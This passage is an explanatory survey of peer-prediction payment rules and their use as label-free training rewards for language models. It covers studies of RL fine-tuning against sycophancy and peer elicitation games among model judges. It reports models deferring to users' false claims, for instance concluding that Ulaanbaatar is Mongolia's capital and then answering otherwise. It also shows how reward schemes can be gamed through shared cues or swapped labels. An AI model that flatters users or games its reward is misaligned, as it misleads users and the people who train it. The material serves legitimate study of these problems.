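Suppose 70 of 100 respondents give the false answer A. The other 30 know that the answer is B and correctly forecast that 70% will say A. Which answer is more common than predicted then depends on what the misled majority expects.

| | Misled majority forecasts 90% for A | Misled majority forecasts 60% for A |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for A | 84% | 63% |
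| Actual vote for A | 70% | 70% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | B (true) | A (false) |
| Information score for saying A | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Information score for saying B | 0.77 | −0.20 |

With these informed respondents, the rule selects the true answer only if the misled majority overestimates how many people agree with it, by forecasting more than 70%. The result also depends on the minority's forecasts. If the 30 informed people instead forecast 95% for A and the others forecast 60%, the average forecast is 70.5% and B narrowly wins.

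The 60% case contradicts the theorem's assumptions. If A were true, even more than 70% of people would say so, so ideal respondents who are unsure which answer is true would forecast at least 70%. People who forecast 60% misjudge how widely others share their evidence. This could happen with a popular misconception whose believers all think it is little-known. The rule would then promote the misconception because it is more common than they predicted.

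The rule also needs an informed minority. If all 100 people say A, no forecast can be higher than the actual vote, so B cannot win. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec has in mind a situation where some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups. When everyone shares an error, nobody has the missing evidence. Suppose every grader relies on the flawed handbook but believes the others judge independently. Whenever the handbook calls an essay good, they all say "good" and forecast that 68% will agree. "Good" is then surprisingly popular even when the handbook is wrong.

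Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can do no better than the evidence respondents have. They add that some people may find forecasting too hard and put down 50%, which brings the result closer to a majority vote. Others may deliberately give a low forecast for the answer they want to win. They suggest paying respondents with the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this.

### Training a model not to agree with the user

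Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to say what the user seems to believe rather than what its own knowledge supports. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy. It treats 64 responses from one model to the same prompt as the answers of 64 respondents. Training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

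The researchers wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions with the help of ChatGPT and checked them by hand. They paired each question with a statement in which a user takes a position. In one example, the user says that they live in Yangon and that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar, and the question is whether Naypyidaw is the capital. During training, the researchers prompt the model to reason, answer true or false, and predict what percentage of people on Earth would say true. They also tell the model that it will earn a reward for an accurate prediction and for an answer more common than expected.

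The model predicts the views of humanity, but the researchers score the prediction against a group of 64 responses, the model's own and 63 others. They use the figure for humanity as a stand-in for the group's figure and did not check how well this works.

To apply Prelec's theory, they make three assumptions:

- Each response acts like a respondent who wants to maximise its score. Its private signal is a random draw from the beliefs that training has given the model. All responses share a prior, and no answer is impossible.
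- A response's signal is informative about how the others will answer.
- Sycophancy affects only the final answer. With some fixed probability a response ignores its signal and repeats the user's view, and otherwise it reports the signal.

On these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a response always scores highest when its forecast of the group's answers is honest. This holds for any group size, but only if the two parts of the score have equal weight. In a large enough group, a response that repeats the user's view also scores lower on average than an honest one, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic.

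They also show that the group cannot raise its average information score above the honest level by adopting a common rule for turning signals into answers. Reporting the opposite of every signal earns the same score as honesty, as it does in other peer-prediction schemes. They argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up reporting opposites, because every mixture of the two strategies scores lower than either one alone.

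The theorems compare rewards but do not prove that training on those rewards makes a model less sycophantic, so evidence for that must come from the experiments.

### What training changed

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. The researchers asked it 100 test questions with and without the user's statement and counted how often the answer changed. This flip rate fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the statement present and fell by two percentage points without it.

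They also trained the same model with other rewards. The changes below are in percentage points and were measured with an ordinary prompt that doesn't ask for a forecast.

| Reward | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, using labels | −18 | +17 |
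| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

The label-free reward reduced flipping about as much as training on correct answers. But the result for the prediction score is hard to reconcile with the theory, because that score does not depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt may discourage agreement with the user, or that responses in the majority may also tend to forecast better, but they tested neither explanation. Until someone does, the theorems explain at most part of the improvement.

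The robust truth serum has a stronger guarantee for small groups, yet it did not help. The researchers conjecture that a mechanism helps only if it rewards rarer answers more, as both the original and the peer truth serum do. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, that the robust version's rewards are much noisier because it scores each response against only two others.

Results on other models were mixed. The flip rate rose by one to three points on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, though Qwen started at only 10% and had less room to improve. In a separate test, a user pushed back over five turns, and all five models held their position for longer on average. The improvement was statistically significant for three.

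Training on labels still takes less computation where they are available. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with correct answers reduced SmolLM3's flip rate to 1%, with about one-eightieth of the computation. Each experiment was a single training run, and none of the models had more than four billion parameters.

### When honesty stops paying more

Prelec identified two conditions under which the advantage of honest answers shrinks towards zero. One is that everyone already knows what share of the group will give each answer. Everyone then forecasts the shares correctly, and no answer is more common than predicted. A model that gives almost the same answer all 64 times comes close to meeting this condition. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on randomness in the model's sampling to keep any one response from predicting the others with certainty.

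The other condition arises when respondents give the same answer for different reasons. Two respondents may both answer "true" after different chains of reasoning, and so have different expectations about how the group will answer. Their shared answer then reveals less about what either of them knows. The theorems rule this out by assuming that signals are informative, but real responses may not satisfy that assumption.

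On an individual question, always repeating the user's view can score higher than honesty. In an example from the study, the forecasts are about 50% for each answer, but 90% of the model's signals agree with the user. Always repeating the user's view then gets an information score of 0.59, against 0.37 for honesty. If only 10% of the signals agree with the user, repeating the user's view scores −1.61 and honesty still scores 0.37. Honesty scores higher on average across the two questions, so the guarantee requires a training set in which the model's expectations are about right overall. The researchers consider honesty's lower score in the first case fairly harmless, because it occurs where the model already tends to agree with the user.

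Poor forecasts are more dangerous. Suppose 70% of responses give in to the user, but every response comes with a forecast that only 10% of people would give that answer. Giving in has an information score of 1.95, and the honest answer scores −1.10. Asking about "people on Earth" makes such forecasts likely, because people in general have not heard the user's claim. The researchers expect sycophancy to rise at first, then fall once the prediction score has corrected the forecasts. Four of the five runs that used parts of the truth serum showed a temporary rise, but each setup was run only once, so this could be chance.

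### When deference is what the responses share

The theorems assume that a sycophantic response still has an honest signal but doesn't report it. Some of the model's reasoning fits this description. In three responses from one training group, the model concluded that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, then answered "false" because the user had said the capital was Erdenet.

In other cases the user's opinion affects the reasoning itself. Before training, the model argued that hydroelectricity was sustainable. When the user disagreed without giving a reason, the model reasoned that the objection was valid and changed its answer. The new answer honestly reports the model's new conclusion. If deference shapes the signal in this way, rewarding honest reports of the signal preserves the deference. Stress tests of internal coherence maximization, another way of getting labels without an answer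 key, deliberately add sycophancy as a pattern that competes with the truth.

Training also stops if all 64 responses repeat the user's view and predict that the whole group will do so, because they all score zero and none is above average. Mytsyk and colleagues rightly note that such deference earns no reward, but it isn't penalised either.

Inaccurate forecasts do not help if the answers are unanimous. Suppose the three responses about Mongolia were the whole group. All three answered "false", but they forecast that 5%, 50% and 5% of the group would give that answer. Each gets the same information score of 2.23, and adding the prediction scores gives totals of −0.77, 1.54 and −0.77. The reward favours the response that best predicted the deference, but the totals sum to zero, so on average the answer "false" is neither rewarded nor penalised.

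If some responses remain honest, the outcome resembles that of the poll above. When 70% of responses defer, the Bayesian truth serum rewards the honest minority if the predictions given with the deferring responses are that 90% will defer, but not if they are that 60% will. Before training, SmolLM3 changed its answer on only 23% of questions, so the experiment gives little evidence about models that defer most of the time.

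Asking a model the same question with and without the user's statement can reveal deference without using labels. The researchers used this comparison to decide which version of a model to keep, but did not include it in the reward. The check can fail, as it did when the Phi-3 model began to give the same answer with and without the statement during training, and its flip rate fell to zero for reasons unrelated to honesty. The researchers noticed because the model's accuracy had dropped, and they used the correct answers to choose an earlier version by hand.

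## Paying for correlation across many questions

The Bayesian truth serum uses respondents' forecasts to judge whether an answer is unusually common. A designer with many similar questions doesn't need the forecasts. If a class marks dozens of essays, the marks on different essays show how often two graders would agree by chance.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh built a payment rule on this idea in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Feng and colleagues later studied this rule with pairs of learners. Suppose Ann marks essays A and B, Bob marks B and C, and neither knows which essay they share. Both earn one unit if their marks on B match, and both lose one unit if Ann's mark on A matches Bob's mark on C.

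In the running example, honest graders agree on 68% of shared essays and 50% of unrelated pairs, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Graders who always say "good" match on B but also across A and C, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Raising the stakes is therefore safer than under Miller and colleagues' rule, because graders who always say "good" earn nothing however much the designer multiplies the pay. If reading two essays takes Ann two dollars' worth of effort, the designer has to multiply her pay by a little over 11 to make reading worthwhile. Everyone saying "good" is still an equilibrium, because a grader who starts reading alone also earns zero, but it no longer pays more than honest grading.

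Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give a short proof that no other pair of strategies does better. For each pair of signals i and j, let

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) · P(j),

the difference between how often the two signals occur together and how often they would by chance. In the running example Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 when the signals match and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 when they differ. The expected pay is the sum of Δ over all the signal pairs for which the two reports match. Honest graders match on exactly the pairs where Δ is positive, so their total of 0.18 is the highest possible.

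Constant answers earn nothing on average because every row and column of Δ sums to zero. Across row i, both P(i, j) and P(i) · P(j) add up to P(i), so their differences cancel, and the same reasoning applies to columns. A grader who ignores her signal collects either all of a column or none of it, so her expected payment is zero whatever the other grader does.

The designer also has to stop respondents from following a prearranged sequence of answers, as Feng and colleagues' learners could. Shnayder and colleagues do this by showing each respondent the questions in a different random order, so a plan to alternate between "good" and "bad" produces no extra agreement on the shared essay.

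### More than two possible marks

With more than two answers, paying only for exact matches can reward graders for being vague. Suppose there are three marks, with these values of Δ:

| | Weak | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| **Fair** | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| **Excellent** | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.15 |

Honest graders earn 0.24, the sum of the diagonal. If both also write "weak" for fair essays, they add the two entries of 0.03 beside the diagonal and earn 0.30.

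Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement mechanism removes this advantage by counting two marks as a match whenever their Δ is positive, so one grader's "weak" now matches the other's "fair". Honest graders collect every positive entry and no negative one, which comes to 0.30, the most any strategy can earn. But writing "weak" for fair essays also earns 0.30, because the mechanism cannot distinguish two marks that have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations.

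The problem is common in real grading. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students on a large online-course platform gave one another on 104 questions. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more. On roughly half of all the questions, no two marks had the same pattern of correlations, so graders who merged marks would earn less under correlated agreement.

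The designer needs to know which correlations are positive, but not how large they are. She can estimate the signs from the reports, using one half of the questions to set the scoring for the other half. Graders might try to distort the estimate, but the true signs allow the highest pay, so with enough questions graders gain almost nothing by distorting it. The guarantee assumes a number of questions that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

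### Why processing a signal cannot add information

Kong and Schoenebeck put these rules into a common framework by paying each respondent for the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe the general form. Let

a(x, y) = p(x, y) / [p(x) · p(y)]

be the ratio of how often x and y occur together to how often they would by chance. For any convex function Φ with Φ(1) = 0, the information between the two is

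Σ p(x) · p(y) · Φ(a(x, y)).

Choosing Φ(a) = a · log a gives the ordinary mutual information, which is 0.10 bits for two honest graders. Choosing Φ(a) = |a − 1| / 2 gives half the sum of the absolute values of Δ, which is the expected pay for honesty under correlated agreement (0.18 in the running example).

The framework works because a respondent cannot increase this quantity by processing her signal. Suppose Ann receives signal x and reports r with probability F(r | x), which depends on nothing but x. The ratio for her report is then a weighted average of the ratios for her signals:

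a(r, y) = Σ w(x | r) · a(x, y), with w(x | r) = p(x) · F(r | x) / p(r).

The sum runs over x, and the weights add up to one. Since Φ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

Φ(a(r, y)) ≤ Σ w(x | r) · Φ(a(x, y)).

Multiplying both sides by p(r) · p(y) and summing over every r and y turns the left side into the information in Ann's report. On the right, the weights for each x add up to p(x), because F(r | x) sums to one over r, so the right side becomes the information in her signal. The report therefore carries no more information than the signal. The same argument applies to Bob.

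This result is called the data-processing inequality, and peer-prediction researchers also call it information monotonicity. If Ann reports honestly half the time and otherwise says "good" without looking, every entry of Δ halves and her expected pay falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

Kong and Schoenebeck assume infinitely many questions, but in practice the designer has to estimate the information from a limited number of reports. Schoenebeck and Yu do this by training a scoring function to distinguish pairs of reports on the same question from pairs on different questions. A poor scoring function can only underestimate the information, so respondents have no reason to distort the training. The method also handles continuous reports, such as drivers' commute times.

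### What "truthful" means

Papers on these mechanisms use the word "truthful" for guarantees of very different strength.

| Term | Exact meaning |
|---|---|
| Truthful | If everyone else is honest, no strategy pays a respondent more than honesty. |
| Strictly truthful | If everyone else is honest, every other strategy pays her less. |
| Informed truthful | No combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest, and any combination in which someone ignores their signal pays less. |
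| Strongly truthful | Every combination of strategies pays less than everyone being honest, except those in which all respondents relabel the answers in the same way. |
| Dominantly truthful | Honesty pays a respondent at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do. |

The first guarantee is very weak, since a designer can meet it by paying everyone a fixed fee. Correlated agreement is informed truthful for every pattern of correlations. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful for two positively correlated signals. It is not dominantly truthful, because if Bob reverses his marks, Ann loses 0.18 by being honest and earns 0.18 by reversing hers.

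None of these definitions accounts for effort. When Bob always says "good", an honest report is still among Ann's best, but only because every report earns her zero.

### The determinant rule

Kong found a dominantly truthful rule that needs only a few questions, which she published in 2020. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two honest graders in the running example, the table has 0.34 in the two cells where they agree and 0.16 in the two where they differ, so the determinant is

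0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09.

With two possible answers, the determinant is zero exactly when the reports are independent. Suppose Ann says "good" with probability u after a good signal and v after a bad one. Her strategy multiplies the determinant by u − v, which lies between −1 and 1, so the determinant keeps its absolute value only if she always reports her signal or always reports the opposite.

The designer cannot observe the probability of each pair of answers, so she splits the questions into two groups and counts how often each pair occurs in each group. The payment is the product of the determinants of the two count matrices. Because the groups are independent, the expected payment is proportional to the square of the probability matrix's determinant, and so is never negative.

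| Ann | Bob | Same-essay minus different-essay agreement | Determinant squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.18 | 0.0081 |
| Honest half the time, otherwise "good" | Honest | 0.09 | 0.0020 |
| Always "good" | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every mark | Honest | −0.18 | 0.0081 |
| Reverses every mark | Reverses every mark | 0.18 | 0.0081 |

For yes-or-no questions, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays twice the determinant. Squaring the determinant removes its sign, so Ann no longer needs to know whether Bob is honest or reversing his marks.

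The drawback is very noisy pay. With four questions, the two honest graders receive nothing about 92% of the time, gain one unit 5.6% of the time and lose one unit 2.4% of the time. If reading four essays takes four dollars' worth of effort, the designer has to multiply these amounts by about 124 to make reading worthwhile.

### How many questions the designer needs

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, asked whether a designer could use fewer questions. They considered every measure that is zero for independent reports and that neither respondent can raise by processing her signal. They looked for payments whose expected value exactly equals the measure.

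With three questions or fewer, the only such measure is zero everywhere. With k yes-or-no questions, the expected payment is a polynomial of degree at most k in the joint probabilities. It must be zero whenever the determinant is zero, and it can never be negative, because a respondent could always get zero by giving a constant report instead of an honest one. Since the determinant changes sign, the polynomial must be divisible by the determinant's square, which has degree four, unless it is zero everywhere.

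With four or five yes-or-no questions, the squared determinant is the only possibility, up to scale. With six, there are others, including one that pays more when one answer is more common than the other. Ordinary mutual information is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of questions gives an exact estimate of it.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only three essays because it assumes that signals are positively correlated. When they are not, its expected pay for honesty is negative. The minimum of four applies when the designer does not know the direction of the correlation.

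Aznag and colleagues also reduced the noise in the determinant rule by averaging over every way of splitting the questions. In the running example with four questions, this cuts the variance of the pay by about 44%.

Another of their schemes needs only three questions on average, but respondents can exploit the variable number. It starts with two questions. If each respondent gives the same answer to both, the questions continue until one particular respondent gives her first answer again, and the payment grows with the number of extra questions. She can raise the payment as far as she likes by avoiding that answer. The determinant rule doesn't have this weakness. In a 2026 note cited by Aznag and colleagues, Frongillo finds that honesty remains optimal under this rule even when respondents coordinate their answers across questions.

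### Swapped labels

Graders who all reverse their marks earn as much as honest ones here too. By the data-processing inequality, swapping the labels cannot increase the information in a report, and neither can swapping them back, so the swap leaves the information unchanged.

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) state in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that no mechanism can make honesty strictly better than relabelling unless its designer can tell which label is which from the pattern of reports with one respondent's labels removed. Knowing that honest marks are positively correlated is enough to identify one respondent's labels, but not to detect a swap by everyone.

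Shnayder and colleagues consider label swapping unlikely in practice because it takes coordination and gains nothing. Their argument is persuasive for their own mechanism, where a grader in the running example who swaps alone loses money. Under the determinant rule, swapping alone doesn't reduce her pay, so a grader who misread the instructions and reversed every mark would have no financial reason to notice.

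### Thresholds that drift

The theory also assumes that each respondent has only one signal per question. The proof above requires that anything Ann shares with Bob affect her report only through that signal. If both can see the typeface and report it, they are not processing their impressions of quality, so the inequality does not apply. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, reporting the typeface would earn 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest marks.

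A grader's impression of an essay is more detailed than "good" or "bad", even without a distracting cue. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), each respondent's signal is a number, and she reports "high" if it exceeds a threshold. In the main example, the signal is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, one shared by all respondents and one personal to each.

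Suppose a teacher announces a threshold of 1, so that about 24% of marks should be "high". A grader whose signal is exactly 1 thinks there is a 66% chance that her peer's signal is lower, since an impression this good is probably partly luck. If the teacher pays for simple agreement, this grader can expect to earn more by reporting "low". As graders like her switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, which gives the next group the same incentive. Frongillo and colleagues show that it keeps rising until everyone reports "low". A threshold that starts below zero falls instead, and zero is an unstable equilibrium.

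Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but causes a different drift. The borderline grader expects 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.10 for reporting "low", since 76% of all marks are "low", and 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 for "high". She therefore reports "high", and the threshold falls until half the marks are "high". At that point a borderline grader is indifferent, and the threshold returns there after small disturbances. The teacher then passes half the essays instead of the intended quarter.

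The determinant rule and the robust Bayesian truth serum have the same stable threshold in this example. This does not contradict the theorems about honesty, which assume that the meaning of "good" is fixed. Here respondents in effect choose that meaning, and under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn the most by calling half of the essays good.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer marks and combining them afterwards. With four marks and a version of correlated agreement that counts neighbouring marks as matches, the stable thresholds in this example are about −0.73, 0 and 0.73, so the teacher can choose to pass roughly 70%, 50% or 30% of the essays. These results come from calculations and simulations of how respondents would adjust, and the researchers did not test the drift on people.

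### Language models as one another's judges

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant rule to language models. One model, the generator, answers multiple-choice questions, and three others, the discriminators, judge each answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator is scored against each of the other two using the product of determinants described above, and its reward is the sum of the two scores. The generator's reward depends on its agreement with the majority of the discriminators.

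The method starts from the probabilities that each discriminator gives to "correct" and "incorrect", and repeatedly shifts them towards verdicts that raise that discriminator's reward, without retraining the models. In the experiments, it worked on eight questions at a time for ten rounds.

Chen and colleagues present three theoretical results:

- With at least two discriminators and four questions, honest reporting is dominantly truthful.
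- Over T rounds, each model's total shortfall from the best fixed policy grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average shortfall disappears.
- The discriminators' policies converge to a unique, truthful equilibrium.

The first result has the same limits as the determinant rule, and it concerns honesty, not accuracy. The second doesn't guarantee honesty, since Feng and colleagues showed that no-regret learners can ignore their signals.

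The third cannot hold for the whole game, because swapped labels earn the same reward as honest ones and constant answers are also an equilibrium. The analysis keeps the policies close to a truthful starting point and assumes that the reward is well behaved there. It therefore describes how nearly honest models might converge, but guarantees nothing about models that start elsewhere.

All the models had about seven billion parameters. The accuracy figures below are percentages.

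| Test | Best single discriminator at the start | Majority vote at the start | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4 | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9 | 70.7 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 62.7 | 50.8 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4 | 9.2 | 22.5 |

The majority vote also beat an earlier method, the consensus game, by about 9 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. The consensus game rewards a generator and a discriminator for agreeing with each other. The GPQA result is less impressive than the improvement suggests, because random guessing among its four options would score 25%.

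The gains are real, but the theory of honest reporting does not explain them well. In that theory a respondent's signal is fixed, and the reward only affects whether she reports it. Yet one discriminator, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 57% to 86% on ARC-Challenge. Either its first verdicts poorly reflected information it already had, or the updates moved its verdicts towards those of its peers. Chen and colleagues suggest both explanations. The three discriminators all finished between 85.0% and 86.2%, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. An experiment could distinguish the two by grouping a strong model with two weaker ones that share a mistake and checking whether the strong one moves towards that mistake.

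No test included a false signal that the discriminators were known to share. Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' judgments are independent given the truth, and justify this by running the models separately. But graders who learned from the same flawed handbook can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. One discriminator was also the model that generated the answers, so it may have been inclined to accept its own mistakes.

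Eight sample questions from ARC-Challenge show that the models can converge on correct or incorrect judgments. The majority was right on five before the game and on six afterwards. All three discriminators at first rejected a correct answer about a tree removing a gas from the air, but accepted it after the game. Another question asked what produces the surface cracks on Europa, a moon of Jupiter. Two of the three discriminators correctly rejected the generator's answer, "tectonic movements", before the game, but all three accepted it afterwards.

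## Peer grading with an easy but irrelevant cue

The guarantees for paying graders by correlation hold only if each grader has a single signal per essay. Gao and colleagues asked what any mechanism can guarantee when graders have two. In their model, reading an essay takes effort, but everyone can see the same irrelevant cue, such as its length or formatting, at a glance.

### Swapping the wanted and unwanted signals

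Suppose graders judge quality perfectly but recognise the typeface only 80% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays 0.50 for honest marks and 0.18 for reporting the typeface. If the two signals swap distributions, the rule pays 0.18 for honest marks and 0.50 for reporting the typeface, because the designer calculates payments only from the pattern of reports.

Gao and colleagues proved that this can happen with any universal mechanism. A peer-prediction mechanism is universal if the designer can run it without knowing the joint distribution of the signals, and with any number of respondents, provided there are at least three. Output agreement, correlated agreement and the robust Bayesian truth serum are universal. Miller and colleagues' mechanism is not, because its designer must know the prior.

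A mechanism elicits a signal if it has an equilibrium in which everyone reports that signal honestly. In a multi-signal environment, respondents have at least two signals that the mechanism elicits, and the designer wants only one of them. There are two theorems:

- For any universal mechanism, there is a multi-signal environment in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant.
- If observing the wanted signal takes effort and observing the unwanted one does not, there is an environment in which the truthful equilibrium is Pareto dominated. Every respondent would be better off if they all reported the unwanted signal.

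The proof of the first theorem starts with two signals that the mechanism elicits, one of which pays somebody more than the other does and pays nobody less. If the designer wants the lower-paying signal, everyone reporting the higher-paying one is still an equilibrium, so the truthful equilibrium cannot be Pareto dominant. If no such pair exists, no signal's equilibrium dominates another's, and the theorem holds immediately. Dominance has to mean that somebody earns strictly more, since otherwise a designer could satisfy the requirement by paying everyone a flat fee.

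The second proof is even simpler, because the two signals can have the same distribution. Respondents then earn the same pay for reporting either one, but only those who report the wanted signal have to make the effort to observe it.

### What the cue pays

In the running example, graders judge quality with 80% accuracy and read the typeface perfectly.

| What everyone reports | Agreement minus chance | Determinant | Determinant squared |
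|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest signal | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| The typeface | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Graders who follow the typeface always agree on a shared essay and agree half the time on unrelated ones, a difference of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Their table of joint probabilities has 0.5 in the two cells where they agree and 0 in the other two, so its determinant is 0.5² − 0² = 0.25. Expected pay under Kong's rule is proportional to the square of the determinant, so graders who follow the typeface earn, on average, nearly eight times as much as honest graders.

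Graders can still gain by following a less clear cue. Suppose a grader values the effort behind each payment at 0.02, so honest grading is worth 0.16 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Following the typeface is worth more if graders read it correctly more than about 78% of the time.

Students in a large class might not agree on which cue to follow. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) reply in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* that students who combine several surface features could still arrive at similar marks. In the running example, even very loose coordination can earn more than honest grading. If each grader picks at random among three unrelated cues, two graders pick the same one a third of the time and earn about 0.17 on average, slightly more than honest graders. With four cues, the average falls to 0.125, which is less than honest graders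 earn.

Language models that grade essays also respond to surface features. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to student work without changing the correctness of its content. Both models tested graded the altered work differently, despite instructions not to let style affect the grade. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that models often mark grammar and writing conventions more harshly than human raters do. Two such graders could agree partly because they react to the same mistakes. Neither study rewarded the models for agreement, so it is unknown whether a peer-prediction reward would make this worse.

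### Checking some essays

The theorems no longer apply if the teacher compares some reports with trusted ones. Suppose a teaching assistant, who is right 80% of the time like an honest grader, marks a random share p of the essays. For each checked essay, a grader earns one unit if her mark matches the assistant's, and loses one if her mark on another essay matches the assistant's mark on a different, unrelated essay. On average, honest marks earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per checked essay, and marks based on the typeface earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

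The simplest scheme pays a fixed amount for every unchecked essay. Gao and colleagues call it "peer-insensitive", because no grader's pay depends on what other graders do. Reading is worthwhile when its gain on checked essays covers the effort:

0.18 · p = 0.02, so p ≈ 0.11.

If the assistant marks slightly more than 11% of the essays, each grader does best to be honest whatever the others do.

The teacher might hope to check even fewer by using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the unchecked essays. Honest graders would then earn 0.18 on every essay, less 0.02 for effort, while graders who all follow the typeface would earn 0.50 on the unchecked ones. The two are equal when

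0.18 − 0.02 = 0.50 · (1 − p), so p = 0.68.

Rearranged as 0.18 · p = 0.02 + 0.32 · (1 − p), this is easier to compare with the first scheme. The gain from checks now has to make up for both the effort and the 0.32 advantage that grading by typeface has over honest grading on every unchecked essay.

| Scheme | Goal | Share of essays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and a fixed payment | Honesty is best whatever others do | 11% |
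| Checks and peer prediction | Honesty pays as much as following the cue | 68% |
| The same, if reading takes no effort | Honesty pays as much as following the cue | 64% |
| Checks and peer prediction | Following the cue is no longer an equilibrium | 76% |

The last figure is higher because a grader who starts reading when the others don't gives up the pay for agreeing with them. She earns 0.18 · p − 0.02 if she grades honestly and 0.50 · (1 − p) if she keeps grading by typeface.

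Gao and colleagues proved that a peer-prediction mechanism never lowers the required rate of checking if, with no checks and no cost of effort, following the cue is an equilibrium that pays at least as much as honesty. They found that every universal mechanism they knew of meets this condition, including the peer truth serum, where honesty and following the cue pay the same. This part of the analysis assumes that everyone reads the cue perfectly and that all its values are equally common.

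They also report that a simpler peer-grading system worked well over three years in a large class. De Alfaro and colleagues (2015) instead arrange students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and a peer-prediction rule gives students in each lower layer their incentive. If the checks keep the top layer honest, honest grading in every layer is the only equilibrium. The drawback is that every student has to know which layer she is in.

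### How far the result reaches

The comparison between 11% and 68% holds peer prediction to a demanding standard. If the teacher only wants honesty to be *an* equilibrium, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs no checks, because an honest grader among honest peers earns 0.16 after effort and has no better option. Checks are necessary only if the teacher is worried that graders will settle on the cue, which pays more, as the fixed groups in the Halloween experiment often settled on an uninformative equilibrium that paid more.

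In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. One of their objections is that Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments. If the teacher multiplies all payments by ten, checks alone need to cover only 1.1% of the essays. This is a good reason not to treat 11% as meaningful in itself, but larger payments don't reduce the checking that peer prediction needs. It still needs checks on about 64% of the essays in the running example, because the payment for reporting the cue is also ten times larger. Where the reward is a course grade, the teacher also cannot raise it indefinitely.

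Their second objection is that a grader's pay need not be a sum of payments for each essay. A teacher could rank the graders by score and pay them by rank, which often motivates effort for less money. But if the total prize is fixed, graders who all follow the typeface share the same money as honest graders would, without the effort of reading.

The third objection, that a perfectly shared cue is an extreme assumption, is the most important. Xu and colleagues measured what share of tasks a designer would have to check to motivate the same effort as peer prediction for the same money. They simulated 50 workers on 500 tasks, with error rates estimated from a real dataset. At a moderately high level of effort, output agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60% of the tasks, and correlated agreement to checking slightly less than 50%. The determinant rule did poorly because its payments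 are very noisy. But simulated workers who made no effort answered independently at random, so they had no cue to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism of peer prediction remains strong where such cues exist. Their example is people who label a language model's answers and find it much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

The theorems show only that each mechanism has at least one bad environment. If graders perceived the most visible cue in a class correctly only 70% of the time, following it would earn them 0.08, and honesty would earn them twice as much. A designer who has good reason to think that the wanted signal is also the most widely shared can still use peer prediction. The 2020 summary accordingly claims only that honesty cannot be Pareto dominant "in every setting".

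Knowing the distribution of the wanted signal helps a designer less than the restriction to universal mechanisms suggests. Suppose the cue is whether an essay's tone is confident, which graders can judge from the first line with 80% accuracy but which is unrelated to quality. Reports about tone then have exactly the same statistical pattern as honest reports about quality. Even a designer who knows that pattern has to pay for both equally, although reporting tone takes less work. Besides using spot checks, her main option is to learn enough about the cue to pay only for what it does not explain. Researchers have proved a similar result for the probes of contrast-consistent search, where no respondent makes any effort.

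### What takes the place of effort in training

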